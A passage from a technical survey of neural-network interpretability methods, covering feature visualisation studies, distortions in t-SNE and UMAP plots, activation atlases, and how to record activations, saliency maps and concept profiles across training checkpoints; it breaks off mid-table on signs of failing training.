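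The usual argument for synthetic images is that they isolate what causes a unit to respond. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square covering part of it. One square lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more.

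Each condition had 50 crowd workers. They were right 60% of the time with no reference images, perhaps because covering the main object is often a good guess. They scored 68% with synthetic images and 66% to 67% with photographs, partly blurred photographs, or a mixture of synthetic images and photographs. The small differences between the types of reference image were not significant, so the study gives no reason to prefer synthetic images for finding causes. People who had seen either kind still often misjudged which part of a photograph mattered.

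### Misleading images

A feature visualisation can also misrepresent how a unit responds to ordinary photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, altered trained networks so that visualising their units produced misleading images. They changed the visualisations of the whole last layer of Inception V1, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units in a layer produce nearly the same picture, with no change in accuracy. An auditor who receives a network from someone else therefore can't rely on these images alone.

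Most networks have not been altered in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues devised a check for ordinary ones. They made a synthetic image for each class, ran it through an unaltered Inception V1, and compared its activations in every layer with those of photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored near 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

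They conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. This seems fair for the class images they tested, but the check covered only the last-layer units of one network. Units in the middle layers could give a different result.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that one can infer little about a function's other values from where it is largest and smallest. For example, for x between 0 and 1, f(x) = x and g(x) = x¹⁰ are both smallest at 0 and largest at 1, so perfect feature visualisations of the two would be identical. But at x = 0.8, f is 0.8 and g is only about 0.11. Without knowing more about the function, one can't tell whether its value at 0.8 is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

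This result concerns what is guaranteed, so it doesn't contradict the experiments in which people did better than chance. A synthetic image can suggest what to test. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using it with photographs for exploration rather than confirmation.

### Scatter plots and the problem of four equal distances

A scatter plot can show thousands of images at once. Researchers record a layer's activations for each image and use them as the coordinates of a point. A layer with 512 units gives each image a point in 512-dimensional space, so researchers must reduce the 512 coordinates to two to draw the plot.

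Four images are enough to make this impossible to do exactly. Suppose each of them activates a different one of four units:

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

Any two of these points are √2, or about 1.41, apart. On a page, three points can be that far from each other in an equilateral triangle, but a fourth point can't be the same distance from all three. In a square with sides of 1.41, the diagonals are 2, so two of the six distances are too long. If we put the fourth point in the middle of the triangle, it is only 0.82 from the others. A reader would take the fourth image for a mixture of the other three, although it has nothing in common with them.

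In three dimensions, at most four points can all be the same distance from one another, and they form the corners of a regular tetrahedron. In 512 dimensions, up to 513 points can.

The two most common layout methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep near neighbours together and give up on most other distances. t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, works like this:

1. For each point i, give every other point j a weight of exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²), where d_ij is their distance in the full space. Divide the weights by their sum.
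2. Choose σ_i separately for each point, so that all points have roughly the same effective number of neighbours. The user sets this number, called the perplexity.
3. Combine the weights from i to j and from j to i into one value p_ij for each pair, scaled so that the values add up to 1.
4. Give the points starting positions on the page and compute similar values q_ij, proportional to 1/(1 + distance²).
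5. Move the points to reduce Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij).

Step 2 makes the size of a cluster in the plot unreliable. In a tight cluster, a neighbour at a distance of 1 with σ = 1 gets a weight of exp(−½), or about 0.61, before the division. In a loose cluster, a neighbour at a distance of 10 with σ = 10 gets the same weight. The two clusters can therefore appear the same size in the plot, although one is ten times as wide in the original data.

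Gaps between clusters are unreliable for a related reason. With σ = 1, points 20 apart have a weight of exp(−200) and points 40 apart exp(−800), both practically zero. The method pushes such points apart on the page, but the weights provide almost no information about which gap should be wider.

UMAP, published in 2018, links each point to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links to the closer ones. It then pulls linked points together and pushes others apart. It also measures closeness relative to each point's own neighbourhood, so the sizes of its clusters and the gaps between them need the same caution, including in plots of units over the course of training.

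### Activation atlases

A dot in a scatter plot doesn't show what the images near it have in common. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, replaced the dots with synthesised pictures. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through Inception V1 and, for each, saved all the units' activations at one random position in a layer. They used UMAP to lay out the million points in two dimensions, drew a grid over the layout, averaged the activations in each cell, and synthesised an image to match each average. They then used gradients to estimate which class's score each average raised most, and labelled the cell with that class.

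The atlas gives an overview that no single heat map could. In one middle layer, animal heads gradually give way to fur, legs, bare ground and then water. But the average in a cell may not match anything the network computes. If two units have activations of (4, 0) for one photograph and (0, 4) for another, the average is (2, 2), which neither photograph produced. Larger cells make this more likely, and Carter and colleagues compare choosing the grid size to choosing the bins of a histogram.

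Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers, so a reader can't use position to follow a feature from one layer to the next. A smooth route across the atlas, such as one from single fruits to piles of fruit, may not be smooth in the full space. Changing UMAP's settings can change the layout, and using t-SNE instead could also change it.

An atlas can still suggest hypotheses that hold up when tested. When Carter and colleagues compared the pictures for "grey whale" and "great white shark", they noticed one that looked like both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about two out of five photographs, or about half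 when the researchers could choose the best corner and size. They had picked the examples by hand, so these figures don't show how often an atlas leads to a correct guess.

### Topographic activation maps

A layout can also arrange units instead of images. *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps* (2022) took the idea from the coloured maps of brain activity that neuroscientists draw from scalp electrodes. For each unit, Krug, Ratul and colleagues computed the average activation for every class and subtracted the average over all classes. They placed units with similar results close together, then coloured each unit red if it was more active than average for a class and blue if it was less active. They filled in the colours between units to make one map per class, with each unit in the same place on every map.

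Filling in the colour between units can mislead. In a t-SNE layout of 128 units from a digit network, red spread into the gaps between units, which wrongly suggested that most units were highly active. After comparing 11 layouts, Krug and colleagues chose one that starts with UMAP and then spreads the units out evenly. The coloured areas then better reflect the number of units, but the gaps between groups disappear. For convolutional networks, the picture also reduces each unit's whole activation map to one colour.

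Krug and colleagues used the method to follow a small digit-recognition network through one pass over its training data, saving the network after each of the 1,875 batches. They computed the layout from the final version and used it for all the earlier ones, so each unit stayed in the same place on the map. Shapes began to appear after about 20 batches, became more detailed after about 120, and changed little after about 500. The maps for "1" and "4" settled earlier than those for "0" and "6".

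A fixed layout is necessary here, because otherwise the picture could change when the network had not. But a layout based on the final version groups units that behave alike at the end of training, so an early version may look disordered even if its units form equally clear but different groups. Repeating the series with a layout from an early version would show how much of the apparent increase in order comes from the choice of layout.

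### Projections in motion

A linear projection, like a shadow, distorts distances more predictably than t-SNE does. It can make two points look closer than they are but never further apart, so clusters that are separate in the projection are also separate in the full space. Clusters that overlap might still be separable from another angle. The Grand Tour therefore rotates the data smoothly through many angles and shows the projections as an animation. Krug and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Li, Zhao and Scheidegger used the Grand Tour on neural networks and found that their network learned some classes earlier than others.

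A view along the first two units shows the four equidistant points at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), where two of them overlap. Rotating the view to the third and fourth units separates those two and makes the first two overlap. Each pair appears at its true distance from some angle, but no single flat picture can show all the pairs at their true distances.

However, the viewer has to remember the earlier angles, and in a large layer most angles show very little. Projecting a 512-dimensional space onto a random plane keeps, on average, 2/512 of the squared distance between two points, so a typical distance shrinks to about a sixteenth. The tour suits a classifier's ten outputs better than a hidden layer with hundreds of units, unless another method reduces the dimensions first.

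### Linked views, depth and animation

One view of the data can show what another leaves out. In a linked display, selecting a cluster in a scatter plot brings up its photographs, their activation maps and the units that respond most, which makes it easier to check whether the cluster means anything. But in the experiment with covered photographs, people who saw both synthetic images and photographs made no better predictions than people who saw only one kind. Those pictures were side by side and not interactive, so the result doesn't settle how useful linked displays are.

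A three-dimensional drawing of a network has room for more units and layers than a flat one, but it shows only one more of the hundreds of dimensions in the data. On a screen, the nearer parts also hide the ones behind them until the viewer rotates the drawing.

Animation can show the order of events, which a still picture has to indicate with arrows or numbers. *NeuroViz* (Sharma and Rawassizadeh, 2026) describes a browser tool that animates the training of small, fully connected networks. The tool draws the network as a flat graph, where green pulses show activations moving forward and red pulses show gradients moving back. Each weight changes only when the gradient reaches its unit, and line thickness can show the weight's size.

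Sharma and Rawassizadeh asked 31 graduate students to try seven tools for 5 to 7 minutes each and rate them on a standard usability questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100:

| Tool | What it shows | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroViz | Animated training, with forward and backward passes | 80.97 |
| TensorFlow Playground | Small networks, updated live during training | 77.82 |
| LLM Visualization | Three-dimensional tour of a language model | 67.18 |
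| Transformer Explainer | Step-by-step views of a language model | 66.85 |
| CNN Explainer | Interactive views of an image classifier | 65.48 |
| GAN Lab | Training of an image-generator type of network on simple data | 64.92 |
| Netron | Still diagram of a network's structure | 59.76 |

The difference between NeuroViz and TensorFlow Playground was not statistically significant. The still diagram scored lowest, but it shows no training at all, so its score can't be attributed to the lack of movement. The three-dimensional tool scored almost the same as Transformer Explainer, which covers the same type of model. There is therefore no sign that depth helps, although the two tools differ in many other ways.

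All the students had studied neural networks before, and the study measured their opinions rather than their understanding. Of the 26 who gave a clear answer, 19 said the tools had changed how transparent they found neural networks. Someone could feel this after watching an animation and still not know which unit lowers the output. The study is therefore weak evidence that people like animated training, and it does not show that animation or a third dimension helps them read a network correctly. A better test would show people the same network in flat and three-dimensional versions, each still and animated, and ask them questions with known answers.

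### Numbers from the full data

The easiest remedy is to check what a picture suggests against the original numbers and print the result beside the picture. If a t-SNE plot seems to show dogs and wolves as neighbours, one can compare the average distance between them with their distances to other classes in all 512 dimensions.

One way to check a whole layout is to count how many of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the full space are still among its ten nearest on the page. In a plot of 1,000 images, random placement would keep about 1% of them. A layout that keeps 30% is far better than chance but still loses most of the neighbours.

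| Picture | Numbers to print with it |
|---|---|
| Saliency map | Positive and negative totals, and the change in score after covering the brightest region |
| Enlarged activation map | The size of the original grid |
| Synthesised image | The unit's activation for it, and its highest activation for a real photograph |
| t-SNE or UMAP plot | The share of neighbours kept, and how much this varies between settings |
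| Activation atlas | The number of activations in each cell and their spread around the average |
| Linear projection | The share of the total variance that the chosen plane keeps |

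## Recording activations and saliency during training

A saliency map or a dissection describes one set of weights, so to find out how a unit came to detect dogs, one has to repeat the measurement on saved checkpoints and keep everything except the weights the same:

1. Choose a fixed set of inputs, the probe set, and the class scores to explain.
2. Save the weights before training starts, then often during the early steps and less often later.
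3. Load each checkpoint, switch off random steps such as dropout, and run the probe set through the network.
4. Read the activations on the forward pass and compute the saliency maps on the backward pass.
5. Store the maps, or a summary of them.
6. Use the same thresholds and colour scales for every checkpoint.
7. Repeat the readings with a second sample of inputs. The difference between the two samples at one checkpoint is the noise floor.

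### Inputs and checkpoints

In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) recorded which words influenced two small language models after each of five passes over the training data. Each recording used the same 500 examples, so that any differences between recordings would come from the model and not the examples.

The choice of probe set can also distort the record. Tan and colleagues took tasks that a language model had failed at an early checkpoint and followed them through 12 later ones. Some of those failures would probably have disappeared by chance, so such a set can make training seem to correct more errors than it did. They compared the same two tokens at each checkpoint, so they were always explaining the same quantity. *Why Does It Look There?* (2026) instead explains whichever class each checkpoint predicts. If the prediction for a photograph changes from "wolf" to "dog",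 the map may change only because it now explains a different score. Making a map for the correct class at every checkpoint avoids this.

Most schedules save checkpoints more often early in training. Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, has 154 for each model. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists them as step 0, ten steps from 1 to 512 at growing intervals, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses an uneven schedule because behaviour changes quickly at first, but saving every step would take too much storage. In a small network, such as the one Krug and colleagues followed, the early phase can be so short that saving once per pass through the data would miss it.

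Researchers who rely on public checkpoints can examine only the points in training that the developer released. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) left out the Bloom models because their available checkpoints probably begin after the change it studied.

Uneven spacing between checkpoints makes rates of change hard to compare, because checkpoints further apart usually differ more. This nearly produced a false result in *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026). The sets of units that responded to 12 pieces of Python grammar seemed to settle near the end of training, but only because the last checkpoints had no distant ones after them for comparison. Dividing each change by the number of steps doesn't solve the problem, since change doesn't grow in proportion to steps. Comparing pairs of checkpoints about the same distance apart is safer.

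The record should also include the untrained network. Random filters already respond more to some images than to others, so a few units may match a concept before any learning. Bau and colleagues dissected an untrained AlexNet for comparison. Saving the random weights themselves is better than saving only the seed that generated them. Wilam can no longer regenerate the untrained network from his study, because the weights depend on the software version and he didn't record which one he used.

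### Reading and storing the activations

In PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, a hook is a function that runs whenever a layer has computed its output. It receives the layer, its input and its output. A programmer can attach a hook to one layer, or to all of them with PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, which is meant only for debugging and profiling. If the hook returns a value, PyTorch uses that value in place of the layer's output, so a hook that only records must return nothing. A hook can also ablate a channel by returning the output with that channel set to zero. A recording hook should copy the output, because some ReLU layers overwrite it, and the programmer should remove the hook afterwards.

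Pareek, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Neuronal Fluctuations*, used hooks to save every layer's weights, biases, activations and gradients after each of 1,000 passes through the data. They could keep everything because their network had two inputs and fewer than 200 units. For larger networks, storage limits what one can keep. AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer has 256 units with maps of 13×13 values, and each value usually takes 4 bytes:

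256 × 13 × 13 × 4 bytes = 173,056 bytes per image

With 10,000 images and 50 checkpoints, this comes to 86.5 GB for one layer. Summaries are much smaller:

| Kept for each unit and image | Total size | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The whole map | 86.5 GB | Nothing |
| One on/off bit per position | 2.7 GB | How strong the activation was |
| The maximum and its position | 0.64 GB | The rest of the map |
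| The maximum alone | 0.51 GB | All information about location |

If a unit moves from responding to a dog's face to responding to the ball beside it, its maximum may stay the same. An IoU can't be computed from maxima either, because it depends on where the unit fired. On/off bits allow an approximate IoU, but one has to choose the threshold before recording. The edges of the active regions will also differ slightly from those in ordinary dissection, which enlarges the map before applying the threshold.

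*OUI as a Structural Observable* (Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) summarises on/off readings further by giving each unit a score. The score is the smaller of the unit's "on" and "off" counts over a batch of inputs, divided by half the batch size. A unit that is on for 30 of 100 inputs scores 30/50 = 0.6, and one that is always on scores 0. Averaging the scores over a layer gives a single number that takes little enough compute to calculate during training. This average shows how evenly the units divide the inputs, but not which inputs they respond to. The paper defines it on the current training batch, so part of any change can come from the new images.

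Saliency maps take even more space because they have one value per pixel. At 224×224 pixels, maps for the same 10,000 images and 50 checkpoints need about 100 GB for each class explained. *Why Does It Look There?* reduces each map to the average saliency in a few types of image region, which is enough to show whether the evidence shifts, for example, from the head to the background.

Keeping checkpoints and computing the maps when needed can take less storage than saving the maps during training. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so 50 checkpoints take about 12 GB. Researchers can also use the checkpoints to investigate questions that nobody had thought of during training.

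### Thresholds and colour scales

If we re-estimate network dissection's 0.5% threshold at every checkpoint, each unit marks the same number of positions every time. The 13×13 maps for 10,000 images have 1.69 million positions in total, so a unit marks 8,450 of them whether it responds weakly or strongly.

If all of a unit's activations grow tenfold during training, the re-estimated threshold does too, so the mask and the IoU stay the same and don't show the growth. Re-estimating can also hide a unit becoming active over more of each image, since the mask keeps only the top 0.5% of activations.

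A threshold fixed at its value for the final network would reveal both changes, but it might leave the early masks empty. The unit would then have an IoU of 0 even if its strongest responses, though still weak, already fell on dogs. Both versions are therefore worth recording, because the re-estimated threshold shows what the strongest responses have in common, and the fixed one shows how strong and widespread the unit's responses are.

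Another approach is to set the threshold based on what would pass by chance. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, study changes in weights rather than activations. For comparisons over time, they use shuffled data to set a threshold that about 5% of weight groups would pass by chance, then report how far the real share exceeds 5%. In network dissection, one could shuffle the concept labels among the images at each checkpoint and compare the real IoU with the IoU for the shuffled labels.

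Colour scales raise the same problem. If a program makes the brightest pixel of every saliency map white, a map with scores of 4 and 1 looks identical to one with scores of 0.4 and 0.1. Dhayalkar's method removes the overall size deliberately, so that texts of different lengths are comparable. It drops the signs, divides each word's score by the total for the text, and measures the drift between successive checkpoints as

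drift = 1 − rank correlation between the two maps

Dhayalkar then looks for the first epoch at which the average of two successive drift values is no higher than the median drift of the whole run. This was epoch 3 in every run. But a five-epoch run has only four drift values, D₂ to D₅. If they keep falling, their median is the average of D₃ and D₄, so the rule always gives epoch 3, however large or small the drift is. A threshold based on the noise floor would avoid this, because a run whose drift stayed above it would not count as settled.

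### When activations and saliency change separately

A record of activations can stay the same while the saliency maps change, and the reverse can also happen. The small network shows both at the input (2, 1):

| Version of the network | Output weights | Activations of h1, h2, h3 | S | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only h1 counts | (1, 0, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | 3 | (1, 1) |
| All three units count | (1, −1, −1) | (3, 1, 0) | 2 | (0, 2) |
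| Incoming weights doubled, outgoing weights halved | (½, −½, −½) | (6, 2, 0) | 2 | (0, 2) |

Suppose training moves the output weights from (1, 0, 0) to (1, −1, −1). The network used to add its inputs, and now it returns twice the smaller input. The hidden units don't change, so dissecting them at both checkpoints would give identical results, but the gradient moves from (1, 1) to (0, 2).

Suppose each unit's incoming weights double and its outgoing weight halves. Because max(0, 2z) = 2 × max(0, z), the activations double and the output stays the same for every input. The saliency map doesn't change, and neither do the contributions, since h1 still adds 6 × ½ = 3. A growing activation alone therefore doesn't show that a unit has become more important.

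Rescaling also weakens the case for a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 4, h1 would appear to switch on after the doubling, although the network's behaviour had not changed. Re-estimating the threshold would avoid this error. Recording contributions alongside activations makes it possible to distinguish such rescaling from growth that affects the output.

### Following a unit within a run and between runs

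Each training step changes a unit's weights slightly but doesn't reorder the units in a layer, so a unit's number identifies it at every checkpoint of a single run. Its role can still change. Wilam tracked units by number and found that the set of units responding most to a piece of grammar kept changing.

Unit numbers can't be matched between two runs that start from different random weights. If we swap h2 and h3 in the small network, along with their weights, the network computes exactly the same function. A layer of 256 units has about 10⁵⁰⁷ such orderings, and nothing in training makes two runs arrive at the same one. If unit 37 detects dogs in one run and lamps in another, the dog detector may simply have a different number in the second run.

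Runs that branch from one partly trained network are an intermediate case. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) cites a 2020 result that such networks stay linearly connected, meaning that mixing their weights in any proportion gives a network that still works well. This suggests that units with the same number still correspond across the runs, though this is worth checking.

Units from separate runs have to be matched before they can be compared. Sorting them by their weights is simplest, but *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a tiny change can reverse the order of two similar units. Giving both networks the same inputs and comparing the units' responses is more reliable. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) chooses the one-to-one matching that minimises the sum of 1 − correlation over the matched pairs.

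Suppose two units in run A and two in run B have these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The method pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 because this gives the lower total, 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Pairing A1 with B1 has the lowest single value, 0.1, but it leaves A2 with B2 at 0.9, for a total of 1.0.

One-to-one matching gives every unit a partner, even if it has no real counterpart. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) accepts a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. In the example, this rule would pair A1 with B1 and leave A2 and B2 unmatched. Some pairs still arise by chance, so a count of matching units needs a baseline. When the researchers shuffled the inputs of one network so that its responses no longer lined up with the other's, they still found roughly 20 to 100 matches.

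*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) instead matches units by their incoming and outgoing weights, which needs no probe set. But doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones would make it look different, although neither its effect on the network nor its correlation with other units would change.

### Calibrated concept profiles

The most complete attempt to make readings comparable across checkpoints is the calibrated concept profile, a method for language models. Wilam introduced it in a single-author preprint in November 2026 and has applied it to only one model, OpenCoder-1.5B, which writes computer code and has 147,456 units in its MLP blocks. A profile scores how strongly each of these units responds to one construct, which is either a piece of Python grammar, such as the "for" loop, or a built-in name, such as "len".

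Wilam starts from the observation that a unit's average response depends on the prompts. A few handwritten prompts fix details such as variable names without anyone deciding what they should be, while passages of real code leave those details uncontrolled. He therefore lists every detail that can vary around a construct, including names, nesting, length and neighbouring code. A program generates prompts by drawing each detail at the rate at which it occurs in 253,398 public Python files, and logs every draw. There are three kinds of prompt:

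- Set A contains the construct in its role, such as a real "for" loop.
- Set B contains the same token in another role, such as the word "for" in a comment.
- Set C is ordinary code, generated without regard to any construct.

For each of 188 constructs, Wilam built two sets of 720 prompts, A and B. Wilam kept the 169 constructs for which the model reads nearly the same token in both sets.

Units differ in how much they normally vary, so a raw difference of 0.5 can be large for one and negligible for another. Wilam uses set C to measure each unit's ordinary mean μ₀ and spread σ₀, separately for 20 kinds of position in a prompt, and converts each activation x to

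z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

A unit's entry in the profile is its average z over set A minus its average z over set B. If a unit with a spread of 0.5 averages 2.0 on real loops and 1.0 on the word "for" elsewhere, its entry is (2.0 − 1.0)/0.5 = 2. The 7,373 units with the highest entries (the top 5%) are the construct's carriers.

To measure the noise, the program generates the whole collection of prompts twice. These twins share eight basic forms of each construct but have different surroundings. If cos is the cosine similarity between their two profiles, the distance between them is

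d = √(2(1 − cos))

The finished model's median cosine of 0.986 gives a distance of about 0.17. Wilam reports any difference between two checkpoints as a multiple of this twin distance. At a typical trained checkpoint, the twins' sets of carriers overlap by 0.84, so about 16% of the carriers differ even when the model hasn't changed. Without the second set of prompts, a researcher could mistake this difference for an effect of training.

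### The nine checks

Before using the profiles, Wilam runs nine checks on the prompts and the model together:

| Check | Question | Result on the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Twin agreement | Do both collections give the same profile? | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| Convergence | How many prompts does a stable profile need? | Median of 56 out of 720 |
| Length | Do longer prompts change the profile? | For a median of 2.4% of units, but up to 55% for one statement |
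| Re-weighting | Does another mix of surroundings change it? | Yes, by a median of 2.34 twin distances |
| Calibration | Are the error intervals wide enough? | Yes at the median, but not for 33 of 188 constructs |
| Companions | Do A and B contain the same neighbouring constructs? | Not for the eight compound statements it applies to |
| Scrambled labels | Does a profile remain when A and B are mixed up? | The real profile is 10.7 times the 95th percentile of the scrambled ones |
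| Split halves | Do two halves of the same set give a profile? | The real profile is 12.8 times that level |
| Smallest spread | Does the lower limit on σ₀ matter? | Hardly, with a median shift of 0.004 twin distances |

The analysis stops only if a profile fails the scrambled-label or split-half check, and the profiles for all 31 constructs tested passed both. The other seven checks limit what the profiles can show. The re-weighting result is the most important of these, because changing the mix of surroundings altered the profile more than twice as much as drawing new surroundings from the same mix. A profile for "for" therefore describes loops in a particular kind of code. Comparisons between checkpoints are safer, since every checkpoint is run on the same prompts.

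### What the profiles can resolve

Wilam recorded 61 versions of the model: 35 from the main training run, 24 from a branch with a falling learning rate, and two untrained. The first 20 trained checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, and the gaps widen later in the main run. He stored averages instead of single activations for most prompts, but the record still takes up 2,022 GB. He released only a sample and the program that can rebuild the rest from the public checkpoints.

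The record can date a change to within 1,000 training steps at best. The median profile moved by 8.56 twin distances over the first interval, and it was still moving by 3.56 at the end of the closely spaced checkpoints. Only one construct, "None", ever moved by less than one twin distance between neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoint spacing therefore limits the precision of the dates more than noise does, and closer checkpoints might have allowed more precise dates.

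These multiples are probably somewhat too high. Because the twins share the same eight basic forms, the distance between them leaves out the variation that other forms would bring. Wilam acknowledges that this distance is too small to use for error intervals, which he gets by resampling the eight forms.

The choice of scale can reverse a trend. Between the first trained checkpoint and the last, the raw size of the response to "for" fell from 184.5 to 96.0, while its size in units of σ₀ rose from 239.6 to 251.5. This happened because Wilam remeasures σ₀, the units' ordinary spread, at each checkpoint, and it had shrunk. Across the 169 constructs, the raw size fell for 148 and the standardised size rose for 144. He now uses raw values to measure the size of a response and standardised values to choose the carriers.

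The set of carriers also depends on the scale. When Wilam used fewer than 20 kinds of position, the new sets overlapped the old ones by only 0.73 to 0.87. A carrier is therefore a unit that stands out against a chosen background, and a different background gives a partly different list.

To check that the carriers matter to the model, Wilam set them to zero and measured the loss where the grammar determines the next token, such as the colon after a loop's first line. This was possible for 16 constructs. In the final model, removing the carriers raised the loss by a median of 0.40 more than removing the same number of random units, which corresponds to dividing the probability of the right token by about 1.5. The effect was larger than the random average for 14 of the 16 constructs, but larger than the effect of each of the 320 random sets for only 8. This is good evidence that the carriers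 matter as a group, but weaker evidence for any single construct.

The profiles also distinguish cases that a simpler tool can't. A linear probe, a small classifier trained on the activations, separated set A from set B with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at every trained checkpoint where Wilam tried it, so its accuracy could show almost no change between those checkpoints. In the profiles, "for" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension, a compact way of building a list, share only about a quarter of their carriers. The loop keyword is a different token when it is indented, and the carriers for the indented and unindented tokens overlap by about half.

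The method can't find concepts that nobody has named. Wilam also had to use public code in place of the model's unreleased training data. He argues that the design would work outside programming if researchers had a list of concepts, a way to recognise them and a suitable collection of ordinary inputs.

A simple way to estimate how much an image classifier's dissection scores vary between samples is to dissect each checkpoint with two separate samples of labelled photographs. If a unit's IoU with "dog" is 0.10 on one sample and 0.12 on the other at the same checkpoint, a rise from 0.11 to 0.12 during training is too small to interpret. The rise may be real for those photographs, but another sample could show a fall.

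## What recordings of training have shown

### Pictures of units at eight checkpoints

Zeiler and Fergus made an early record of units during training. They chose units at random from each layer of their ImageNet classifier and visualised them after 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 64 epochs (passes through the training data). For each unit at each checkpoint, they found the training photograph that activated the unit most and used the deconvnet to draw the pattern the unit had responded to.

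The lower layers settled within a few epochs, but the upper layers developed only after 40 to 50. Zeiler and Fergus took this as a reason to train networks until they have fully converged. The figure of 50 can't be checked against the published pictures, because there are none between epochs 40 and 64. Zeiler and Fergus also lowered the learning rate (the size of each weight change) by hand whenever the validation error stopped improving, so some of the late development may be due to smaller steps rather than longer training.

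Some units' pictures changed abruptly between checkpoints because a different photograph had come to activate the unit most strongly. For example, one photograph might activate a unit at 5.0 and another at 4.9. If training moves these values to 5.0 and 5.1, the picture switches from the first photograph to the second, although neither activation has changed by more than 5%. Showing the unit's response to the same few photographs at every checkpoint would avoid such jumps.

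Zeiler and Fergus also watched the first layer during training and saw that a few filters had grown to dominate the others. To correct this, they scaled down any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1.

### Counting detectors in AlexNet

Bau and colleagues dissected the fifth convolutional layer (conv5) of their scene-trained AlexNet at checkpoints up to 2.4 million iterations, where each iteration is one weight update on a batch of 256 images. Object and part detectors began to appear at about 10,000 iterations, a little over one pass through the 2.4 million training images.

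"Network Dissection: Quantifying Interpretability of Deep Visual Representations" found no evidence that units switched from one category of concept to another during training. In particular, units in the conv5 layer did not become texture or material detectors before becoming object or part detectors.

Checking this claim about individual units would take a table of every unit's label at every checkpoint. The published curve isn't enough, because if ten texture detectors became object detectors while ten unlabelled units became texture detectors, the number of texture detectors would stay the same.

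### Comparing units from different checkpoints and networks

Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, introduced ConceptEvo, which places units from any checkpoint or network in one shared space:

1. Find the 10 photographs that most activate each unit of a fully trained network, VGG19.
2. Give each of these units a list of 30 numbers, and adjust the lists so that units with photographs in common get similar ones and random pairs of units don't.
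3. Give each photograph a list of 30 numbers too, so that averaging the lists of a unit's photographs roughly reproduces the unit's own list.
4. For a unit from another checkpoint or network, find its 10 strongest photographs and average their lists.

Only the last step has to be repeated for each new checkpoint. That step took less than an hour with 120,000 ImageNet photographs, while one epoch of training ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, took 1.56 hours.

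The space comes from a finished network, so it has the same bias as a layout based on the final checkpoint. If an early unit responds to a pattern that VGG19 doesn't distinguish, the method still places it among VGG19's concepts. A unit's position also depends on only ten photographs.

To test the space, Park and colleagues showed 260 people groups of six units, each represented by nine image patches. Five of the units were close together in the space or chosen by hand as similar, and the sixth was random. People selected the units that seemed to belong together. The researchers scored these choices by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People mostly agreed with the groups, with scores of 0.90 for groups from a single trained network and 0.86 for groups from different networks and epochs. The researchers didn't ask them to judge whether a unit's path through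 the space was real.

### Reversing a unit's change

Park and colleagues also estimated which changes in units helped a network recognise a class. For one image, they multiplied the change in a unit's activation map between two checkpoints by the gradient of the class score at the earlier one:

S = Σ (∂score/∂activation) × (new activation − old activation)

The sum runs over the positions in the map. A change's importance for a class is the share of that class's images for which S is positive. One unit in VGG16 switched from responding to orange circles to responding to hands, and this change had an importance of 0.92 for the class "bow tie". Over 70% of the bow-tie photographs showed a person wearing one.

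They tested the scores by reversing the changes. In each layer, they ranked the units by importance and divided them into quarters. They then gave one quarter its activation maps from the earlier checkpoint and kept the rest of the network at the later one. For VGG16, they compared epoch 5 with epoch 21, and epoch 21 with epoch 207.

In VGG16, InceptionV3 and ConvNeXt, reversing the most important quarter of the changes lowered accuracy the most, averaged over 100 classes. Reversing a random quarter lowered accuracy less than reversing the second most important quarter but more than reversing the third. Reversing the least important changes sometimes raised accuracy, which suggests that some changes interfere with recognising a particular class.

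Mixing old activation maps with newer weights can harm a network just because it wasn't trained with that combination. But reversing a random quarter creates a similar mixture, so this effect alone probably doesn't explain the differences between the groups.

Another limit of the importance score is that it counts only the sign of S, so a change that raises the score by 0.01 on every image gets an importance of 1.0, while one that raises it by 10 on 60% of images gets 0.6. It also misses changes in how later layers use a unit. In the small network, changing only the output weights leaves every unit's S at zero, even if it changes what the network computes.

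### Signs of failing training

ConceptEvo also gives a measure of how varied a network's units are. Park and colleagues calculated the differential entropy of the units' positions, which is higher when the positions are more spread out. They compared a well-trained VGG16 with three networks whose learning rates were too high:

| Network | Learning rate | Epochs | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
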